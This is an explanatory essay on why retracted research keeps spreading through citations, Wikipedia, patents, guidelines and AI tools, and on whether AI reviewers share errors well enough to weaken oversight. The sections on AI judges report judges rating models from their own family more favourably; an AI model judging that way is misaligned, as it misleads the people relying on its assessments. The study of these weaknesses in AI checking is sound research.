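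Whether a reader learns that a paper has been retracted depends on where they look. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, cite a check of 150 retracted papers. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, labelled all 150 as retracted, while one version of the nursing database CINAHL labelled none. Publishers had marked 88% of the PDFs on their own websites. A researcher who reads a copy saved before the retraction won't see any of these labels.

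### Citations after the notice

In one of the largest studies of post-retraction citation, Hsiao and Schneider searched freely available articles for sentences that cited any of 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed. They found 13,252 such citations published after the year the cited paper was retracted, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

The test was fairly generous. A citation counted as acknowledging the retraction if a word such as "retracted" appeared within five sentences of it, or if the article also cited the retraction notice. If an article acknowledged the retraction once, all its citations of that paper counted. Citations that didn't acknowledge the retraction appeared in much the same parts of an article as citations from before it, which suggests that authors were still using the papers in the same way.

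Not all of these citations spread an error. Many are passing mentions, and a journal may retract a paper for plagiarism or duplicate publication when the finding itself is sound. Authors can also have good reasons to cite a paper they know was retracted. Of the 722 citations that acknowledged the retraction, 62 presented the paper as an example of problematic science and 35 explained why a review had left it out.

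Old retracted papers do tend to stop being cited. Hsiao and Schneider called a paper active in a given year if anyone cited it in that year or later. Between 2013 and 2020, the active share of retracted papers fell from 80% to 25%. Some of this fall is artificial, because the data end in 2020 and a paper counted as inactive may be cited again. Among other papers of the same age with the same number of citations, the active share also fell, from 60% to 26%, so the decline may have little to do with retraction. But matching papers by their total citations would hide any citations that retraction had already prevented.

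Comparisons with similar papers from the same journals suggest that retraction reduces citations by between 35% and 65%. But even a 65% drop leaves about a third of the citations, and some groups of papers show no drop. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes work by Hugo Studd and colleagues (2026) on 172 papers about clinical trials, all by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and put other notices on 41. Citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a paper had a notice.

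Timing may explain this. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and the notices came after five years on average, when interest was probably about to decline anyway. Studd and colleagues think the result applies more widely, because the papers appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. Jodi Schneider, who has worked on several of the studies above, isn't convinced. The study also included only 23 retracted papers, so it could have missed a modest effect.

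Some retraction notices are hard to see, even for careful authors. A reader of the Retraction Watch article downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers by another researcher from Web of Science. The word "retracted" appeared only in the field for article type, so the reader's reference manager, EndNote, did not flag the papers.

Citations can rise after a retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* covers 887 papers, of which about 70% were cited after their retraction and about 30% were cited more after it than before. The second figure may overstate the problem, because some publishers retracted large numbers of paper-mill articles soon after publication, before they had much time to collect citations.

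Publicity seems to make citing papers more likely to mention a retraction, though most retractions never make the news. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a notorious paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* fully retracted in 2010. Hsiao and Schneider cite a finding that 72% of the paper's citations from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. Another study found that 47.5% did so for two retracted papers on Covid-19.

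### The omega-3 trial

In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a trial of omega-3 fatty acids in people with COPD, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. A diet rich in omega-3 appeared to reduce inflammation and help patients exercise. The journal retracted the paper in October 2008 because the authors' university had found that one of them had falsified data.

In Web of Science, the paper had seven citations in the two years before its retraction and 14 in the two years after. Researchers later searched more widely and found 116 citations between January 2009 and the end of 2019. They could read 112 of these, and 107 (96%) didn't mention the retraction. Three of the five that did were by members of the same research team. The other two were a survey of retracted drug studies and a Cochrane review.

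Forty-four of the 107 described the trial's methods or results in detail. These included a chapter in a book promoting omega-3 oils and the 2017 teaching materials of a European clinical nutrition programme.

The claim also reached publications that never cited the trial. The researchers checked 152 publications that cited one of the recent papers describing the trial without a warning, and judged that 23 may have passed on the trial's claims. Eighteen of those had relied on the same review article. In another case, an Irish supplement shop recommended omega-3 fats to athletes, partly because doctors sometimes gave the fats to COPD patients. The shop cited a review article that cited the falsified results.

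Anyone who tried to check whether the paper had been retracted would have struggled. In 2020, none of the full-text copies that the researchers found online carried a retraction label. The retraction notice's heading didn't include the paper's title, so a search for that title on ScienceDirect, the publisher's platform, listed the notice 82nd out of 194 results. Scopus had recorded the notice as an erratum, a notice of a minor correction. Only one of eight databases reliably led readers from its record of the notice to the notice itself.

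By 2020 nobody had published another trial on the same question, so researchers also had nothing to cite instead. Anyone who believed the falsified result would have had little reason to run another trial, so the retracted paper may have delayed a study that could have replaced it.

### Wikipedia, patents and medical guidelines

Retracted results also reach people who never read journals. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without noting the retraction. The rest mentioned it from the start.

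Among Wikipedia citations to retracted papers, those that needed repair lasted a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a repair only when an editor removed the citation or put a warning in the text, since many readers never look at the reference list. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences and over seven years in the life sciences.

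A program called RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with Retraction Watch's database and flags the matches. Editors repaired flagged citations faster than unflagged ones. The flags plausibly caused this, since a volunteer can't keep checking every reference on a page, but the difference in speed doesn't prove it. Editors still do the rewriting and have to decide whether a sentence stands without its source.

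Patents also cite retracted papers. Retraction Watch reports on a study that found 401 such US patents. For 195 of them, the inventors filed the application after the retraction.

Medicine has the most direct route from a retracted paper to a patient. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question and often pools their results, and the authors of clinical guidelines rely on such reviews. Because larger trials usually count for more, one bad trial can decide the answer. Suppose a falsified trial of 600 patients reports a benefit of 10 points, and two sound trials of 200 patients each find none. Weighting by the number of patients, the pooled benefit is

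(600 × 10 + 400 × 0) / 1,000 = 6 points

and without the falsified trial it is zero.

AusDoc's *Retracted studies ‘contaminate’ 157 clinical practice guidelines, BMJ study finds* reports that researchers traced retracted trials through systematic reviews into 157 guidelines. That figure doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong or how many patients suffered. Shivantha and colleagues describe cases in which the advice changed. In one case, a single trial had dominated the evidence on the fetal pillow, a device used in Caesarean sections. Guideline authors revised their advice after the trial was retracted. The revision came five years after the first concerns about the trial.

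Guideline writers don't have to wait for a journal to retract a paper. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine dropped a trial from its thyroid guideline when the journal had published only a correction. Dropping the trial reversed the society's advice to prescribe the hormone levothyroxine to some women with infertility.

### Why a trained model keeps a retracted claim

Training a language model adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit the text it reads. The weights then reflect the claims in that text but don't record which document each claim came from, so developers have no simple way to remove what a trained model learned from a retracted paper.

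The training text is also lopsided. The researchers who followed the omega-3 trial read 144 publications that cited it, including some from before the retraction, and only five criticised it or mentioned the retraction. The other 139 treated the trial as sound, and a model could be trained on all of them. The training text might also include the retraction notice, but such notices are short and often don't repeat the claim they withdraw. If a journal retracts a paper after the developers have collected their training text, that text can't include the retraction.

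An AI system can avoid citing retracted papers by looking them up online, but only if it checks for retractions without being asked. It also has to reach a database that records the retraction, and the databases often disagree. Then it has to tell the user about the retraction or leave the paper out.

### Tests without a lookup

In a 2026 test, researchers asked three open models, running offline, whether each of 161 well-known retracted papers had been retracted. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no 82% of the time, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. When the models correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it, sometimes in convincing detail.

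The models rarely made the opposite mistake of saying that an unretracted paper had been retracted. In a check of 34,070 unretracted papers, the researchers counted only 55 such errors. This low count is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that always answered "not retracted" would have made none.

Users seldom ask about retractions, so Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini a task in which a retraction should have mattered. They asked it to rate the research quality of 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or other known problems. The model assessed each paper 30 times from its title and abstract, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned the problems.

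The model's training text ended in October 2023, so it contained no record of later retractions. That explains some of the failures, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know a paper's current status.

Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of its answers were yes or leaned towards yes. Some of these may have been right, since a claim can be true even if it came from an unreliable paper. But the model also endorsed at least one statement that researchers had shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

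### Tests of search tools

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools, including three made for researchers, between June and September 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

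| Tool | All five answers right | Recommended without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 papers | 3 of 15 papers |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three research tools, Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace, came last. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may search their own collections of papers, which aren't regularly updated from PubMed or similar sources. If so, a specialised tool can be worse than a general one because its copy of the literature is older.

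The scoring was strict. A tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it got no credit, and a set of five answers failed if one was wrong. The last column, however, may make the tools look better than they are, since a tool might leave a retracted paper out of an overview just because it didn't find the paper or selected another. Labenbacher and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the wrong answers came from missing data or from how the model used the data it had.

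When each question was asked twice, Consensus gave one right and one wrong answer for about a quarter of them, while ChatGPT 4 did so for fewer than 3%.

A different test shows what can happen when a model can only roughly identify who is unreliable. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were Boldt papers that journals had not retracted, and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt.

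On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The author's reputation may have partly influenced which papers they flagged.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much more capable models, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. But even a more capable model can't take account of a retraction issued after its training unless it looks the paper up. Ordinary software can easily check references against a database, so developers don't need to leave this to the model.

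### Following a result through three papers

Before it finishes a paper, an AI research pipeline could check for retracted references by comparing each reference's identifier with the Retraction Watch data that Crossref now distributes openly. It could repeat the check every night for papers it finished years ago, which hardly any human author does.

Checking references isn't enough, though, because an error can reach papers that don't cite its source. Take the soil additive that seemed to raise wheat yields by 12% because someone had pasted a column one row too low. Call the paper that reported this A. Paper B uses the 12% to work out whether the additive is worth buying. On a field that yields 8 tonnes per hectare, the increase is 0.96 tonnes, worth $192 at $200 a tonne. The additive costs $120 per hectare, so the farmer gains $72. Paper C, about regional policy, cites B but not A. It multiplies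 the $72 by 10,000 hectares and recommends a subsidy.

When a journal retracts paper A, a reference check flags paper B, which cites A. It doesn't flag paper C, which cites B but not A, because none of the papers C cites has been retracted. The omega-3 claim reached the supplement shop through the same kind of indirect citation.

To catch C, the pipeline has to record what each result was calculated from:

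| Result | Value | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| A: increase in yield | 12% | A's field measurements |
| B: gain per hectare | $72 | A's 12%, the wheat price, the cost of the additive |
| C: regional gain | $720,000 | B's $72, the area of farmland |

The pipeline can now follow the record from A to B to C and mark the results of B and C as unsupported. If somebody has also corrected A's spreadsheet and found a true increase of 3%, the pipeline reruns B's calculation, and the extra wheat is worth only $48. The farmer's gain of $72 becomes a loss of $72, and the region's gain of $720,000 becomes a loss of the same size.

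Often there is no corrected figure. If A reported invented measurements, nobody would know the true increase, and the pipeline should leave the results of B and C blank until someone runs a new trial. It should also leave alone a paper that mentions A only in its introduction, since that paper's results would not change. The record therefore has to show whether a paper used a result or only mentioned it.

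The hardest case is a paper that uses a result without citing it. A model writing paper C might repeat from its training data that the additive earns farmers about $72 per hectare, and no record would connect C to A. A pipeline could prevent this by rejecting any outside number without a source, much as AutoResearchClaw rejects a draft whose results contain numbers it never measured. This rule would be much harder to enforce for a general belief, such as that the additive is worth studying.

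AI systems have an advantage because they can log where every figure came from as they work, which a human researcher would find tedious. Rerunning B and C would take seconds because both are calculations. If B had been a second field trial designed around the expected 12%, rerunning it would take another growing season.

### Cochrane's flagging system

In 2026, Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews in health, began using Retraction Watch data to tag retracted studies in its database of trials and match them to the reviews that include them. It gives priority to studies that contributed to a review's findings over those that appear only as background or were already excluded from the review.

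Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* (2026) reports that just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews had retracted studies in their analyses. That is about 90 reviews that doctors and guideline authors may be using. Cochrane adds a warning note to each affected review and asks its authors to check whether the conclusions still hold.

A review's findings sometimes stay the same without the retracted studies. Cochrane checked a 2016 review of drugs to improve fertility in women with polycystic ovary syndrome, which included four studies that journals had since retracted. It found that removing them wouldn't change the overall findings.

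Another trial run, on a review of antioxidants for reduced fertility, shows how long the process used to take. In December 2023 an outside tool, the Feet of Clay Detector, flagged four retracted papers in the review. Cochrane added a note a year later. By March 2026 the count had risen to seven retracted studies and two with expressions of concern, and Cochrane announced that it would leave all nine out of the next update.

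People still make the decisions. Those Cochrane consulted couldn't agree on how much retracted data should lead to the retraction of a whole review. Some thought 15% was enough, others wanted more than half, and some thought that retracted data alone would rarely justify it. Authors who remove a retracted study also have to do a full update, with a new literature search, before publishing the new result. Otherwise the new date could mislead readers into thinking the review is current.

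An AI agent could recalculate the pooled result within minutes of a retraction and might do much of the new search. Cochrane plans to automate more of the tagging and to alert authors when a journal retracts a study they have included. But the system flags only the review that included the retracted trial, so anyone who relied on that review to write a guideline still has to notice the note. The system also sends an alert only after a journal retracts a trial, so none of the 628 papers still awaiting a decision in April 2024 would have triggered one.

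## Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes as AI authors

Reviewers and replicators may notice something the author missed, but they add little if they have the same blind spots. A spellchecker that accepts "form" where the writer meant "from" will accept it again on a second run. When one language model reviews another's paper, the value of the review depends on how much their mistakes differ.

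### How much extra checkers add

Suppose an editor asks several checkers to estimate the chance that a finding will replicate, and averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. Errors that the checkers share don't cancel. For n equally accurate checkers, the number of independent checkers who would give an equally good average is

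effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Twenty checkers with ρ = 0.5 are worth 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. A thousand would be worth just under 2, and no number is worth more than that, because the limit is 1/ρ.

This formula is about averaged estimates. Looking for mistakes is different, because one reviewer who spots a mistake is enough, and it survives only if everyone misses it. Suppose five checkers each miss 30% of errors. If they miss them independently, all five miss 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every checker, perhaps because the paper contains no trace of them. Each checker then has to miss only about 22% of the other errors to reach 30% overall, and the share that all five miss is

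10% + 90% × 0.22⁵ ≈ 10%

That is about 40 times as many missed errors, from checkers who look just as good individually. Adding fifty more would hardly change it.

The correlation between pairs of checkers doesn't reveal this problem. In the example it is only about 0.26. Suppose instead that each checker misses 53% of the hard half of errors and 7% of the easy half. Each still misses 30% overall, and the correlation is about 0.25, but only 2% of errors get past all five checkers, and almost none would get past twenty.

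### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more often. Accurate models also agreed more often than weak ones, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

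Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are tempting and would tempt people too. Accuracy can also make models look alike. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of the questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of this form:

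similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

Newer models show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.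 The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction". Some of these shared errors may arise only because the models use that word differently from most people.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen would have expected only about 2.3% from the correlations between pairs of models. The result is consistent with some errors being invisible to every model, though 17 problems are few, and a misprint in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a smaller test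 in which all four models chose D on a science question whose official answer was B.

### Choosing a checker from another developer

A natural precaution is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is

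p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap between independent checkers, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Some invented error rates show which matters more:

| False claims each checker accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Making the checkers more accurate helps far more than making them less alike. The two correlations in the table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But 8.9% of false claims still got past both models in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly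 worse than same-family pairs.

An editor who replaces a good checker with a weaker one from another company could therefore miss more errors. The two models in each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs also came from different developers. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, 0.60.

### Whether AI judges favour similar models

Shared errors can make an AI judge lenient without any favouritism. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and the judge would have got 50 of those questions wrong too. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 50, the judge will approve the 30 that match its own. If they match on only a third, it will approve about 17. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models in this way, especially models from the same developer. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, by marking right answers wrong.

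Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right more often, 51% of the time compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

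Self-preference is harder to measure without an answer key, because a Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be picking the better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the others. Judges from all four model families tested favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. They also found text from their own family easier to predict, and this familiarity statistically accounted for much of the preference.

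These were older open models, and their sensitivity to answer order was a bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judge's verdict changed 55% of the time.

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't seem to do much to stop AI judges from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant preference for models from a judge's own family, and *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of such preferences among leading models.

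The preference therefore probably varies with the task and the models. A preference of a few percentage points could decide which of two similar papers gets accepted, but catching errors depends more on whether the judge can detect them.

### Whether people are more independent

Human scientists also share training, literature and methods, so the question is whether AI systems share more of their errors than people do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists reviewers' shared biases, the field's shared assumptions and AI agents' shared weights as sources of correlated error.

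In the most direct comparison, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another and checked whether both made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human.

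The difference in review length exaggerates this gap. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms and made about four each, while people made about nine. If two reviews make four criticisms each, three matches are 19% of the 16 possible pairs. If they make nine each, three matches are under 4% of the 81 possible pairs. Three out of four is still a much larger overlap than three out of nine, but the AI reviewers were presumably listing their most important points, and people might agree more if they did the same.

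Two AI reviewers differed less from each other than an AI reviewer did from a human. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points in a given human review, and another human raised about 26%, so replacing one person on a panel with an AI would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were criticisms that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing the whole panel would be worse, since three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of a human reviewer's points.

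*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in an earlier study cited by Spiro. By the formula for averaged estimates, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

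However, some of the 0.77 comes from surprising outcomes. If two forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points, even if they reached their forecasts independently. The human figure may also be based on different kinds of questions.

Kohli's comparison also favours people, with a panel of ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges and the nine models equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten answers at random from the 100 that people had given to each item. The majority of those 100 answers also defined what was correct, so a mistake that most people made counted as the right answer.

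*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports how four models and human raters judged 999 images in a test on synthetic legal evidence. Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. Together these studies make it likely that current models share more errors with each other than people do, though none gives a reliable figure for how much more. They better support the narrower claim that people and models tend to miss different things.

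### Ways to make a check more independent

Using several models can help, depending on how their answers are combined. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it, and the systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. Kohli took a majority vote, in which eight wrong models can outvote one that is right, and the panel hardly beat its best member.

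Listening to every lone objection also leads to more false alarms. If five checkers each wrongly object to 10% of sound papers, independently of one another, 41% of sound papers will receive at least one false objection.

A different type of AI may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. This may be because all the judges read the scoring rules too literally, or because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Using different models can avoid the closed loop that Jeannot describes only if the models make different mistakes.

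Changing the method of checking often helps more than adding readers. In the earlier example, all five checkers missed the same 10% of errors. A new kind of check that found half of these would reduce the share missed to about 5%, which extra readers could not do however many were added. If someone has pasted a column of wheat yields one row too low, five models reading the finished paper will probably all miss the mistake, but rebuilding the table from the original field records would expose it. If the field records are also wrong, someone has to collect new data.

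Gorbett and colleagues offer an easy check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a consistent mistake, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

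Formal proof is the most independent check where it is available, because Lean's kernel, the program that verifies the proof, is not prone to a language model's errors. A person or an unrelated system still needs to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

In fields where formal proof isn't possible, human reviewers can provide an independent check. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey of committee members at a large AI conference, in which 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and about 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These are opinions, but they fit the evidence that human and AI reviewers miss different things.

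### When diversity helps and what it costs

Even researchers with no shared faults can all reach the same wrong conclusion if they rely on the same early evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Simulated researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is better, though they don't know it. In each round they test whichever treatment looks better to them and share the results with their contacts.

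Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 60%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has a 17% chance of curing four or fewer. If every researcher hears about this result and takes it seriously, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If each researcher hears only from two neighbours, somebody is more likely to keep testing the new treatment. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups reached the right answer more often, but took longer.

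Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers then abandoned the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s. The study had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, so a few researchers who kept testing the hypothesis with another stain could have corrected the error much sooner.

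Strong initial opinions can also keep some researchers working on a neglected idea, even if everyone shares their results. But Zollman found that combining strong opinions with limited communication worked badly, because some researchers then held on to the worse option for too long.

The benefit of limited communication also depends on the problem. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found it mainly when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small trials and little difference between the options. On easier problems, researchers could share everything and get the answer sooner with little loss of reliability.

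Groups of AI agents can easily share everything. The five agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August did so, which made sense because they received a fairly reliable benchmark score after each attempt. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where one result is much weaker evidence, it may be better to keep some agents apart for a while, even though they will duplicate work and take longer to agree. Separating copies of the same model would stop them from all following one unlucky result, but it wouldn't remove their shared blind spots.

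## Whether checking can keep pace with production

Even good checkers will fall behind if the number of papers grows faster than the number of checks. AI speeds up both production and checking, so whether uncorrected errors accumulate depends on how fast each grows and on which parts of checking still need a person.

### A simple model of uncorrected errors

Suppose that 1,000 new errors enter a field's literature each year, and that each remaining error has a 10% chance of correction per year. At first the stock of errors grows, because 10% of a small stock is fewer than 1,000. Once it reaches 10,000, researchers correct as many errors as they add, and it stops growing. With a new errors a year and a yearly chance c of correcting each one, the stock settles at

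uncorrected errors = a / c

Now suppose AI multiplies both the field's output and its errors by ten, but also triples the chance of correction to 30%. The stock of uncorrected errors settles at 10,000 / 0.3, or about 33,000. That is more than three times as many as before, but the literature eventually becomes ten times as large, so the share of results that are wrong falls to a third of what it was. Someone who picks a paper at random is less likely to get a wrong result, but a company that bases a safety assessment on everything its agents have written has more than three times as many errors in its evidence.

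The outcome is much worse if researchers can correct only a fixed number of errors a year. In this example, they corrected 1,000 a year before AI. If they can't correct more, and 10,000 new errors now appear each year, the number of uncorrected errors grows by 9,000 a year. It reaches 100,000 after ten years and keeps growing. Tripling the staff only slows the growth to 7,000 a year.

Optimists such as Leike, or Kaurov and Oreskes, in effect assume that the chance of correction, c, stays steady or rises, because people can copy an AI checker as easily as an AI author. Bowkis and colleagues assume something closer to the fixed case, because people still have to make the hardest judgements. They also expect the surviving errors to be harder to find, which would lower c.

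On the third view, the other two are right about different errors. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 new errors each year are easy to check and have a 90% chance of being corrected in any given year, while the other 1,000 have a 1% chance. The number of uncorrected easy errors would level off at 10,000, and the number of hard ones at 100,000. The hard errors would take centuries to reach that level, but they would outnumber the easy ones after about eleven years.

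The model treats *a* as given, although AI could also change how many errors each paper contains. If output rose tenfold and errors per paper fell to a tenth, *a* would stay the same.

### More papers, and fewer clues to their quality

Submissions to the main track of the AI conference NeurIPS rose 75% in two years, from 12,343 in 2023 to 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). Some of that increase must come from the boom in AI research, which would have drawn more people into the field even if none of them had used AI to write their papers.

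Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by leaving out the core AI subfields. They looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and compared authors who had started using language models with similar authors who hadn't. After adopting the models, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 52.9% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% more on SSRN (social science and law).

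The comparison doesn't prove that language models caused the increase, since a researcher with several papers to finish has more reason to try a language model. The data end in June 2024, when the models mostly helped with writing. Current models can also run the analysis, so the effect may now be much larger.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Complex prose was never good evidence of careful research, but reviewers and editors who used it as a rough guide now need another. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation or university instead.

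Paper mills add to the number of articles that need checking. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated that suspected paper-mill articles were doubling every 1.5 years and retractions every 3.3 years. Over six years, those rates would multiply the articles by 16 and the retractions by about 3.5. They also describe editors who collude with authors to publish dubious articles in bulk, and extra reviewers won't help a journal whose editor takes part in the fraud. AI makes paper-mill articles cheaper to produce, but paper mills were a serious problem before ChatGPT, so AI didn't create the gap between their output and retractions.

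Authors can also produce weak papers quickly without inventing anything. NHANES, a large American health survey, publishes its data for anyone to use. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak, Spick and colleagues, 2025) counted papers that used these data to link a single factor to a single condition. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, and 190 appeared between January and early October 2024. Of the links reported in 28 such papers on depression, only 13 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A survey covering 200 habits and 50 illnesses offers 10,000 pairs to test. Even if no pair were connected, about 500 would look significant at the usual 5% level, and each could become a paper.

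### How overload invites more submissions

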